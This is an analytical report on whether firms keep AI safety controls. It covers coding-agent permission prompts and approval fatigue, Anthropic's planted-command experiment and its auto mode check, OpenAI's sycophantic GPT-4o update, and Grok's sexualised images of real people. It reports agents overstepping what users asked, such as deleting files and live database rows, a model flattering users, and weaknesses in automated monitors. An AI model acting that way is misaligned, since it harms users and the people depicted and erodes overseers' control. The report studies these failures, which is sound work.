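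If firms are keeping human approval for longer, that supports the engineers' case, because nobody forced the firms to do it. But the reason for the change is unclear. Firms might have seen their own agents fail, read about other firms' failures, or heard from an insurer. The largest group of August respondents, 30%, also expected their reliability spending to grow most in human review, but 26% chose monitoring tools, and the difference was not statistically significant.

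### Separating cause from selection

A vendor with usage records could improve on all these comparisons without running an experiment. It could compare the change in firms' launches after they adopted a control with the change over the same period at similar firms that adopted it a year later. Suppose the early adopters went from four launches a year to seven, while the later adopters went from four to six. Looking only at the early adopters would suggest that the control added three launches a year, but two of these would probably have happened anyway.

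Comparing each firm with itself over time removes fixed differences between firms, such as size, but not differences in timing. A firm may buy governance software in March because it plans five launches in April, and the software would then appear to have caused them. The comparison should also count every project from the day it starts, including those the firm later abandons. Otherwise a control that stops bad projects early would appear to prevent launches.

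Chance can solve the timing problem. Databricks could take customers without its governance tool and offer a random half of them a free year. Not everyone would accept, and some of the others would buy the tool anyway. Suppose 40% of the customers with the offer used the tool and 10% of those without it did. If the first group averaged 2.15 launches and the second 2.00, the effect on each customer that took up the tool because of the offer would be

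(2.15 − 2.00) / (0.40 − 0.10) = 0.5 launches

This works only if the offer has no effect on launches except through the tool. If the offer included a consultant who helped build the agents, the tool's estimated effect would also include the effect of the consultant's work.

A large company could run a similar trial on its own. If it plans to give 40 teams a new monitoring system but can only connect ten teams a month, it could choose the order at random. Every team would eventually get the system, and for three months the company could fairly compare teams that have it with teams still waiting. One company probably has too few agents to measure rollbacks accurately, though. A trial would need about 330 agents in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a drop in the rollback rate from 74% to 64%. A vendor with 20,000 customers could find that many.

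Even a perfect trial that measured rollbacks would not solve Sinch's problem. A control that helps firms notice faults would still raise the rollback rate, so someone has to measure the faults separately. Outside testers could send the same set of difficult messages to every firm's agent and record the mistakes. They could then check which of these the firm's own monitoring had caught.

Two independent checks can also be used to estimate how many faults both have missed. Suppose the shop's monitoring finds 40 faults in its refund agent, outside testers find 30, and 20 faults are on both lists. The monitoring caught 20 of the testers' 30 faults, so it probably catches about two-thirds of all faults. If 40 faults are two-thirds of the total, the total is about 60. The two checks found 50 between them, so about ten remain undiscovered. The true number is probably higher, because both checks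 tend to find the obvious faults and miss the obscure ones.

The same method can test human approval. A firm can slip known errors into a reviewer's queue and count how many the reviewer approves.

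## Does human approval work in daily use?

Coding agents, which write and run software for developers, offer the best evidence on human approval because developers answer many approval requests and the software can record every answer. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested more than a thousand people by planting one dangerous command among the ordinary coding-agent requests each person was approving, and most people approved it.

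### Permission prompts and approval fatigue

A coding agent edits files and runs commands, which might list the files in a folder or delete a customer database. Before many of these actions, the agent traditionally pauses and shows the developer a permission prompt. The developer can approve the action, refuse it, or tell the agent to stop asking about actions of that kind.

Most approval requests are for harmless actions, and each one interrupts the developer's work, so people stop checking closely what they approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, often because the alternative was "hundreds of prompts per session". In 31 reports, including some of those 80, the prompt showed a command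 but not what it would do to the files.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. About half of active command-line users have written standing rules that approve some commands in advance, and many of these rules are broad enough to allow almost anything.

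The 97% figure alone is weak evidence of fatigue. If one request in a thousand were dangerous, a perfectly careful developer would approve 99.9% of them. The same users reject 39% of the plans in which Claude describes how it intends to do a task, which is more telling. People evidently push back when they have something meaningful to read. But a developer may reject a plan just because another design would be neater, so the 39% doesn't measure how well people spot danger.

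Developers who carefully review the code their agents write don't always review the agents' actions as carefully. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. So did 67% of the other developers, a difference that could be due to chance.

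Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful. Of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues accounted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more requests. Developers working on systems whose failure could injure people or disrupt operations also reported approving actions less carefully than others did, for six of the seven types of action. These results are self-reported, but they give little support to the idea that reviewers take more care when more is at stake.

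### The planted-command experiment

For its experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, and approving it did no damage.

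The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated check, called auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check did equally well throughout.

Auto mode uses a separate AI model to compare each proposed action with what the user asked for. It blocks actions that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's systems. The agent then looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. The software returns to manual approval after repeated blocks.

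Anthropic also reported how often the testers and the check disagreed, and the rest of this table follows from its totals:

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If every command had needed approval from both a person and the automated check, they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. That is little more than half a percentage point better than the automated check alone.

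A catch rate this low would also remove most of the benefit of review in the earlier 50-step example, where a reviewer who repaired 80% of faulty stretches raised the success rate from 36% to 83%. A reviewer who repaired 13.6% would raise it to only about 42%, and one who repaired 5% would raise it to about 39%. These figures are only illustrative, because Anthropic measured the catch rate on dangerous commands, and a developer might be much better at noticing that an agent has opened the wrong file.

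Anthropic designed the experiment and published the results, and it benefits commercially when its agents run longer without interruption. The testers weren't working in their own code, so they had little to lose. Some may have assumed nothing in a test environment was worth protecting, which would make approving a destructive command fairly reasonable. Anthropic also doesn't say whether it chose the timing of the planted command at random. If it didn't, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been those who clicked fastest, and fatigue would explain only part of the fall from 17% to 5%.

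The automated check may also do worse on real mistakes than on clearly dangerous commands. Anthropic's earlier engineering post reports a test of auto mode on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. The check missed 17% of them, though with so few cases, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. Anthropic warns in the post that auto mode is "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure".

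Clearer instructions seem to help with this problem. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) tested permission checks from three vendors, including Anthropic, and found that they work better when someone states exactly what the agent may do.

### Better prompts and fewer prompts

People did much better than 13.6% in two experiments that gave them clearer prompts and nothing else to do. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny requests from an agent. In one scenario, the user has told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and asks to send it to the auditor. A conventional prompt names the file and the recipient, and both look fine. The researchers' own prompt repeats the user's restriction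 and says that the file came from raw invoice rows.

Volunteers approved 55% of unsafe requests with the conventional prompt and 24% with the new one. Most of the improvement came from having more information. A plain chronological log of the same facts reduced unsafe approvals to 33%, and the difference between the log and the new prompt could be due to chance. The new prompt also raised the typical decision time from 16 seconds to 33, and volunteers refused harmless requests slightly more often. For a developer who answers 100 prompts a day, the extra reading would take nearly half an hour.

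*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people from outside the software industry as they supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the task, such as reading private messages. People who reviewed each action from a plain-language description stopped 60% of the unwanted ones.

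In both experiments, though, people saw many bad requests in a short time. Half of all requests were bad in one experiment, and seven of 18 were bad in the other. Anthropic's testers saw one bad request in a whole session, which is closer to normal work. People tend to miss things they rarely see, so better prompts would probably not close the whole gap.

Asking less often doesn't reliably solve the problem either. Another group in Yan's experiment first set standing rules for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. This cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 11, but people stopped only about 40% of the unwanted actions. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the assistant did ask, they approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions. Yan recruited some of this group later instead of assigning them at random, which makes the comparison weaker.

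In Yan's remaining group, a model screened the actions and referred all seven unwanted ones to participants, who approved 46% of them. A firm's automated check can therefore flag every bad action, and the firm can still stop only about half of them if the person making the final decision tends to approve.

### Evidence from real sessions

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to this. A model graded each session for how much harm the agent did and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Deleting rows from a live database, for example, counted as serious harm. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

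These percentages depend on which sessions the safety systems flagged. If the systems flagged auto mode sessions 2.6 times as often as manual ones, serious harm would be equally common in both modes. Users also chose their own mode. Anthropic recommends reviewing high-stakes changes by hand, so developers working on live databases, where agents have more opportunity to do serious damage, may have been more likely to keep manual approval.

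Anthropic reports that users on its business plans who adopt auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for review). Some of this difference could be a selection effect, because the most productive developers may have been the keenest to adopt it. If auto mode caused even half of the difference, a firm has a strong commercial reason to stop asking people for approval, whatever the effect on safety.

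### How developers oversee agents

The prompts are only part of developers' oversight. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers, held in July and August 2025. The developers set limits on an agent before it started, agreed a plan with it and reviewed the finished code, but they rarely watched it work.

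Developers relied on shortcuts for much of the final review. They treated a good plan as a sign that the agent had done what the plan described, and passing tests as a sign that the code was correct. They skimmed the agent's summaries, and some trusted the agent more the less they knew about the subject. One had released a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. Others were much stricter, and one said, "I read every single line."

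These shortcuts may be sensible. Correcting a plan takes far less time than repairing a finished program, and the high rejection rate for plans in Claude Code suggests that people take this step seriously. But checking a plan only helps if the agent follows it. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, and the developers mostly gave their agents small tasks. Agents now run for much longer, so people can miss more of what happens between the plan and the result.

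*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that the design of agents makes people worse at overseeing them. A user has to do the job while judging a fast stream of actions. As the agent improves, the user intervenes less often and gets less practice at the work, and so is least prepared when a rare, serious failure occurs. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this as an irony of automation.

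They also warn of a feedback loop in which developers of AI systems treat approvals as a sign of good work and train on them, so that tired users reward agents for producing confident summaries that are easy to approve. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving. OpenAI advises keeping human approval until confidence in the agent grows, but a firm following this advice could mistake approvals from tired staff for proof that the agent is reliable.

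Mitchell and colleagues recommend remedies including regular breaks, practice without AI, planted errors, and reviewers who don't benefit from approving the work. They doubt that better tools will be enough, because a tired person may not read a better explanation either.

Their paper is an argument and contains no new measurements of overseers. Much of its evidence on declining skills comes from other uses of AI, such as essay writing. Anthropic's experiment fits the claim that people tire within a session, but does not show whether they lose skill over months. Some evidence also suggests that people learn to direct their attention better. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, experienced users let the agent proceed without approval more often but also interrupt it more often.

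### Twice as many code changes

A colleague usually also reviews finished code, submitted as a pull request, before it joins the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief told staff to double their output with AI within a year. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21 to 44, and the share that undid an earlier change didn't increase.

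Review changed a great deal over the same period. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with written comments from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The company's total number of pull requests also roughly tripled, so for every 100 at the start, the approximate numbers are:

| | Before | April 2026 |
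|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a person | 89 | 211 |
| With a human reviewer's comments | 39 | 65 |
| Reviewed by software | 19 | 260 |
| Not reviewed by a person | 11 | 99 |

People were reviewing more than twice as much code as before, yet the amount that no person reviewed had grown about ninefold.

The missing reviews may still have been needed. As with Sinch's rollbacks, a low rate could mean either few faults or poor detection, and people were now checking a smaller share of the code. He and colleagues warn that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that becomes hard to maintain. Their findings are still useful as evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, which a firm might have expected after abandoning a working control.

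The company was also an unusually favourable setting, with many new projects and no limit on spending for AI tools. He and colleagues' main estimate is that individual developers' use of AI raised their output by about half, and that changes affecting everyone at once account for the rest of the doubling. Early adopters were already much more productive before they adopted the tools, and a similar selection effect could inflate Anthropic's 25%.

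Other organisations show a similar but less clear pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations and found that, throughout the period, people reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no signs of AI use. Among the contributors with the strongest signs of automation, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024, before they had AI agents, to below 30%. Their rate was already well below 80% before they had agents, so AI can't account for the whole gap.

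Writing more code doesn't necessarily produce much more finished software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) uses data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a code-sharing site, to compare those who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. Developers who used every type of tool studied, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, saved 180% more sets of code changes, but they worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases. New apps became more common in app stores, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise.

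Demirer and colleagues think human work, such as reviewing code and preparing releases, is the bottleneck. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A simple version of their model shows why. If code X and human effort H matter equally at one stage and both start at 1, output is

Y = (½·X⁻³ + ½·H⁻³)^(−1/3)

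Doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output by 21%, and even unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. The equal weights on code and human effort are invented, but the gain in output is limited whenever the two are such poor substitutes.

The cost of human review (c in the inequality V + q·s·L > c) is much higher than a reviewer's salary, because every hour of delay holds up work that the firm could otherwise ship. At first, a firm's release figures will look equally good whether it automates review well or just reviews less.

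### Replacing a control or dropping it

An automated check can replace permission prompts if it lets through no more harm than they did, whereas switching the prompts off with nothing in their place removes a control. If an agent attempts N dangerous commands a year and the control catches a share r of them, N·(1 − r) get through.

In Anthropic's experiment, 86.4% of dangerous commands got past the testers and 11% got past auto mode. At those rates, auto mode would let through as many dangerous commands as the testers did if agents attempted nearly eight times as many. If people caught 60%, as they did with Yan's plain-language prompts, the figure would be a little under four times. The commercial purpose of auto mode is to let agents do more work unattended, so it could let more harm through over a year even if it catches a much larger share of dangerous commands than people do.

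Whatever replaces approval prompts also has to catch the mistakes that people used to catch. When Wu and colleagues asked developers why they interrupted agents, 65% said the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, and only 34% mentioned risky or destructive commands. A check for dangerous actions will not stop a harmless command that serves the wrong purpose. Automated tests or human review of plans can catch some of these mistakes, but a firm that removes the prompts without using either has replaced only part of what the prompts did.

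Someone also needs to test the old and new controls on the same faults. The company that He and colleagues studied may have replaced human review well, but nobody has published how many planted errors its human or automated reviewers would catch. Anthropic has made such a comparison, but customers who rely on it would learn more by repeating it on their own code.

By 12 November 2026, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions started in auto mode on every plan, except under the configuration for American health-privacy rules, which still started in manual mode. Manual mode is safer only if the people approving requests have the time and information to refuse some of them, which insurance claim reviewers, for instance, may not have.

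For dangerous commands, the evidence favours the engineers' view, since the automated check saves time and probably stops more harm than hurried human approval. The online shop could use a similar check on its refund agent's payments. But neither a permission prompt nor an automated check would catch a wrongly refused refund, because the agent can refuse one without permission.

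## When a control lowers usage: ChatGPT and Grok

An approval prompt takes up the time of a firm's developers. On a consumer chatbot, a control can also reduce usage. People may return less often to a chatbot that disagrees with them, and some will leave one that refuses to make sexual images. When a control lowers usage, V is negative in the inequality V + q·s·L > c. Managers can see the drop on a daily chart, but they can't see most of the harm. In 2025, OpenAI and Elon Musk's company xAI each released a product that some of their staff had doubts about. OpenAI withdrew its update within days, while xAI restricted its image tools in stages and never completely.

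### What an A/B test can detect

An A/B test gives two versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of users and compares what the groups do. Random assignment avoids the selection effects that make vendors' surveys hard to interpret. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company uses such tests to compare thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two answers, and patterns of use.

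A firm can count return visits the next day, but harm may take months to appear and may affect very few people. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reports that in late 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users, equivalent to 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose a firm tests a new version on 100,000 users and compares them with 100,000 on the old one. If the new version raises next-day returns from 50% to 51%, 1,000 more users come back. If it also raises the share of users with these signs by a fifth, from 0.07% to 0.084%, about 14 more users show them.

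| | Users who return the next day | Users with signs of psychosis or mania |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 50,000 | 70 |
| New version | 51,000 | 84 |
| Difference | 1,000 | 14 |
| Difference that chance could easily produce | up to about 440 | up to about 24 |
| Users needed per group to detect the change reliably | 39,000 | 620,000 |

The firm would see a clear gain in usage and nothing alarming about mental health. Yet among 800 million weekly users, the same increase would mean 112,000 more people with these signs. This also assumes that the firm is counting them, but in April 2025 OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress.

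Heavy use can also be a bad sign. Someone in a crisis who chats for six hours a day counts as a loyal user in the firm's figures. OpenAI and MIT ran a month-long study of 981 people recruited to use ChatGPT daily, and those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The study doesn't show that heavy use caused those outcomes, since lonely people may talk to a chatbot more.

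### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model. In one stage of its training, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and OpenAI adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the habit of flattering users or agreeing with them regardless of the facts.

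Each change had looked good when OpenAI tested it alone. An invented example shows how that can happen. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user ratings have weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the flattering answer wins when

0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w > 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w

which happens when w is above one third. If two separate changes each add 0.2 to w, starting from zero, neither is enough to make flattery win, but the two together are.

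Before launch, the update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, and none of the launch tests specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model, which it calls a "vibe check", and some of them said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the test results and user data, and launched the update.

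OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April. By Sunday 27 April, it could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model reads before every conversation. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

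OpenAI then promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, and to do so based on testers' judgement even when A/B results look good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and said it might let volunteers try some updates early.

The programmer Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting the tests overrule the vibe checks. That is easy to see in hindsight, but at the time OpenAI had a vague objection from a few employees and approval from a larger number of users, and employees can be wrong about what users need. OpenAI has not published how often testers had objected to earlier updates that turned out fine, which would help in judging the decision.

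### The version called HH

Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some with the company's approval and others anonymously. Four unnamed employees said the winner of the A/B test, known internally as HH, made users more likely to return each day. An unnamed member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said the team thought HH seemed off, and three employees, also unnamed, said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy.

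The employees' account conflicts with OpenAI's. The company wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. If the employees are right, OpenAI overruled a specific warning about the fault that later embarrassed it, which is harder to forgive than ignoring the general unease OpenAI described. In both accounts, favourable results from users outweighed the experts' doubts.

The rollback also left much of the problem in place. OpenAI replaced the version that users were mocking with GG, a version from late March that had a milder form of the same fault. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had publicly said that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, which included GG. Going back further would have meant losing improvements in maths, science and coding.

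The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. By November 2025, OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits, including one from the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager. He began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March, before the April update, so HH can't explain how those conversations started. The cases show that the risk went beyond one bad release, but not how many of these crises would have happened without a chatbot.

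OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. In August 2025, it replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusions. Psychiatrists at Stanford University and the nonprofit Common Sense Media found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over many exchanges. OpenAI also added reminders to take breaks and alerts for parents, and began searching conversations for discussions of self-harm.

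Some users found GPT-5 cold. In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees who had access to OpenAI's Slack. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. That month, Altman said that the company had mitigated the serious mental health problems and that customers could soon choose a friendlier personality. Letting users choose a friendlier tone doesn't necessarily bring back the old dangers if the other safeguards work. But OpenAI was under pressure to raise usage again within about two months of releasing the safer model.

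### How xAI loosened Grok's limits

Grok is xAI's chatbot. People can use it in its own app or inside X, the social network that Musk bought in 2022. Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, in *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation from February 2026, drew on documents and on interviews with more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI and with people familiar with Musk's thinking. Many of the main claims depend on two or three people each:

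| What the Post reported | Evidence |
|---|---|
| From spring 2025, Musk pressed staff to make Grok more popular and promoted a measure called "user active seconds" | Two people |
| xAI had told staff to skip sexual material, so that Grok would not learn to make it | Three people |
| xAI had dropped that rule by summer 2025 | Two people |
| The AI safety team had two or three members for most of 2025 | Two people |
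| Safety staff at X repeatedly warned managers that the tools could make sexual images of children or celebrities | Two people |
| xAI asked staff to sign a waiver accepting work with sexual content | A copy of the waiver, confirmed by two former employees |
| xAI instructed a chatbot companion to be jealous and to expect users' "UNDIVIDED ADORATION" | Source code that the Post verified |

The size of the safety team is a slightly misleading measure of how many people could have stopped the images, because that team dealt with major dangers such as cyberweapons, and a small group of senior leaders had other safety duties. Three of those leaders announced in early December that they were leaving.

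That month, xAI built its image-editing tools into X, so anyone with an account could alter a photograph of a real person. X normally caught child sexual abuse material by comparing images with a database of known material. This control could not catch images that Grok had just made, because they were not in any database.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok generated 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, of which about 23,000 appeared to depict children. The group is a longstanding critic of Musk, and "sexualised" is a broader category than "illegal". Even if the true figures were a tenth as large, the women and children in the images would have had no say in xAI's decision or share in its earnings.

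### xAI's response and Grok's popularity

Musk and xAI did not answer the Post's detailed questions. Musk said publicly that he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok". He said Grok would refuse to make anything illegal and that the company immediately fixed faults exposed by "adversarial hacking".

On 9 January, xAI limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, but non-subscribers could still make images in the separate Grok app, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). Later that month, X said it would stop users creating images of real people in revealing clothing in places where such images are illegal, but The Post found that Americans could still make them in the app. In February, Reuters found that Grok was still sexualising images of people. A later Reuters report in The Star, *Exclusive-SpaceX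 warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026), concluded that the restrictions seemed to have slowed the abuse without stopping it. xAI also began hiring more safety staff.

Grok did become more popular. Its average daily downloads were 72% higher from 1 to 19 January than in the same part of December, according to the market research firm Sensor Tower. *Inside Grok's pivot to porn*, Dodds's article for the Independent, reported that Grok had been dozens of places below ChatGPT among free iPhone apps but ranked sixth in the United States in early February. Some people may have downloaded Grok to make sexual images, but others may have read about it in the news or wanted the new model that Musk was promoting. Downloads also don't measure how many people kept using it.

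The financial figures are just as hard to interpret. *SpaceX Listed Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* draws on the prospectus of Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, which had bought xAI. Grok had 1.9 million paying subscribers at the end of March 2026. Revenue from Grok and X subscriptions together rose by $177 million in the first quarter, while advertising sales fell by $100 million. SpaceX blamed the fall on an overhaul of its advertising tools, but some advertisers may also have left because of the images.

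### Investigations and the EU ban

Governments reacted within days. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok on 10 and 11 January. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation on 12 January, and California's attorney general opened another on 14 January. Later that month, the European Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. French authorities searched X's Paris offices on 3 February.

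Penalties have been much slower. The Commission's investigation was still unresolved on 3 December 2026, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026). Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok, although X is supposed to use these reports to identify such dangers. One had classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". The EU did fine X €120 million in late 2025, but for breaches such as deceptive blue checkmarks (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*).

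In Britain, Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the regulator narrowed its case to illegal content in October. It was still gathering evidence and had made no provisional finding against X.

Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has also banned "nudification", the use of AI to make realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of an identifiable person without explicit consent. A parallel clause covers child sexual abuse material. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026), the ban applies to systems sold without reasonable safety measures as well as to apps made for the purpose. A company therefore cannot lawfully offer a general chatbot in the EU without working safeguards. Kitson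 (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples.

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, that is €700 million. If leaving out the safeguards would earn the company an extra €50 million a year, the expected fine exceeds the gain only if the company sees more than about a 7% chance each year of receiving the maximum. Rare or much smaller fines would not outweigh that gain. In the week before the ban began, 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia had no proper framework to enforce it (The Brussels Times, *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect*, 2026).

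### Did safety pay in the end?

Both companies reversed course, at least partly, so someone could argue that the market and the law had made carelessness unprofitable. The details of the two reversals make this less convincing:

| | ChatGPT, version HH | Grok's image tools |
|---|---|---|
| What the company overruled or removed | Expert testers' doubts | Rules on sexual content and, reportedly, warnings from safety staff |
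| Gain in usage | More daily returns in the A/B test, according to unnamed staff | 72% more downloads, for uncertain reasons |
| How long the gain could last | About four days after release | At least several weeks |
| Who bore the harm | Users, especially vulnerable ones | Mostly the people in the images |
| What led to the reversal | Complaints and ridicule from users | Public condemnation, national blocks and investigations |
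| What remained | An earlier sycophantic version | Some ability to sexualise real people |

The best evidence that safety controls make financial sense is SpaceX's reserve for probable litigation losses, which was roughly $530 million by May 2026, according to Particle.news' *SpaceX Tells Investors Grok’s Loose Guardrails Create Legal Risk*. If all 1.9 million Grok subscribers paid the lowest American price of $10 a month, they would bring in $228 million a year. The reserve is more than twice that, and the looser rules can have attracted only some of those subscribers. But only part of the reserve relates to the Grok images, and nobody outside the company knows how much.

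SpaceX evidently still thought looser limits were worth some risk. In a warning to investors quoted by PC Gamer, it said that features such as Grok's "Spicy" mode could bring lawsuits, regulatory action and a loss of advertisers, but it kept offering the mode. This doesn't mean the company was willing to accept the abuse of real people, since adult images of imaginary people are legal in many places. Some large customers also stayed. Soon after the scandal, the Pentagon announced that it would use Grok on its classified networks, as *The Trump Administration's Grok Dilemma* (Branch, 2026) points out in presenting the advocacy group Public Citizen's side of the debate.

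OpenAI's faster reversal fits the view that firms respond when their own customers notice a fault. HH irritated its users, who complained at once, and complaints from paying users could get the fault corrected in a weekend. Grok's users had got the images they asked for, and the people in those images were often not customers, so correcting that fault took outside pressure.

Even a large bill may arrive too late to affect a launch. Raine's parents sued four months after HH's release, and SpaceX disclosed its reserve about five months after xAI put the editing tools on X. A manager with a year-end target for daily users has little reason to give up visits now to avoid a lawsuit next summer, which is another example of the problem of measured and unmeasured goals.

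Judging from scandals also introduces a selection effect. HH and the Grok images became famous because they were extreme enough to cause an outcry, and the outcry made them expensive. GG had a milder version of HH's fault, and OpenAI put it back into use for hundreds of millions of people.

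## Human checks under targets and deadlines: insurance, house buying and driverless cars

OpenAI and xAI could overrule employees who had doubts because neither company needed their signature to launch. Health insurers in many American states do need a signature, because a company doctor must review a claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. These insurers can't openly drop the check, but they can give the doctor less time or freedom to decide, as patients accuse two large insurers of doing. Zillow, which bought houses with the help of an algorithm, and some makers of driverless cars weakened human checks while they were trying to grow.

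### Batches of denials at Cigna

Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, uses a process called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis, to check many bills for cheap, common tests. The bill arrives after the patient has had the test and includes one code for the test and another for the diagnosis. Software checks the two codes against a list of the tests Cigna accepts for each illness. If the pair is on the list, Cigna pays automatically. If it isn't, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor whom Cigna employs to decide claims.

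In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, citing internal documents and interviews with former staff, reported that doctors at Cigna denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each and did not open the patient's file. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor said. Each month the company sent its medical directors a scorecard showing how many PxDx cases they had cleared. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in two months.

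At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours of doctors' time. Five minutes each would have taken 25,000 hours, or about 78 doctors working full time for the two months. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive who led the development of PxDx, told the reporters that manual review would be an "administrative hassle" and require hiring many more medical directors.

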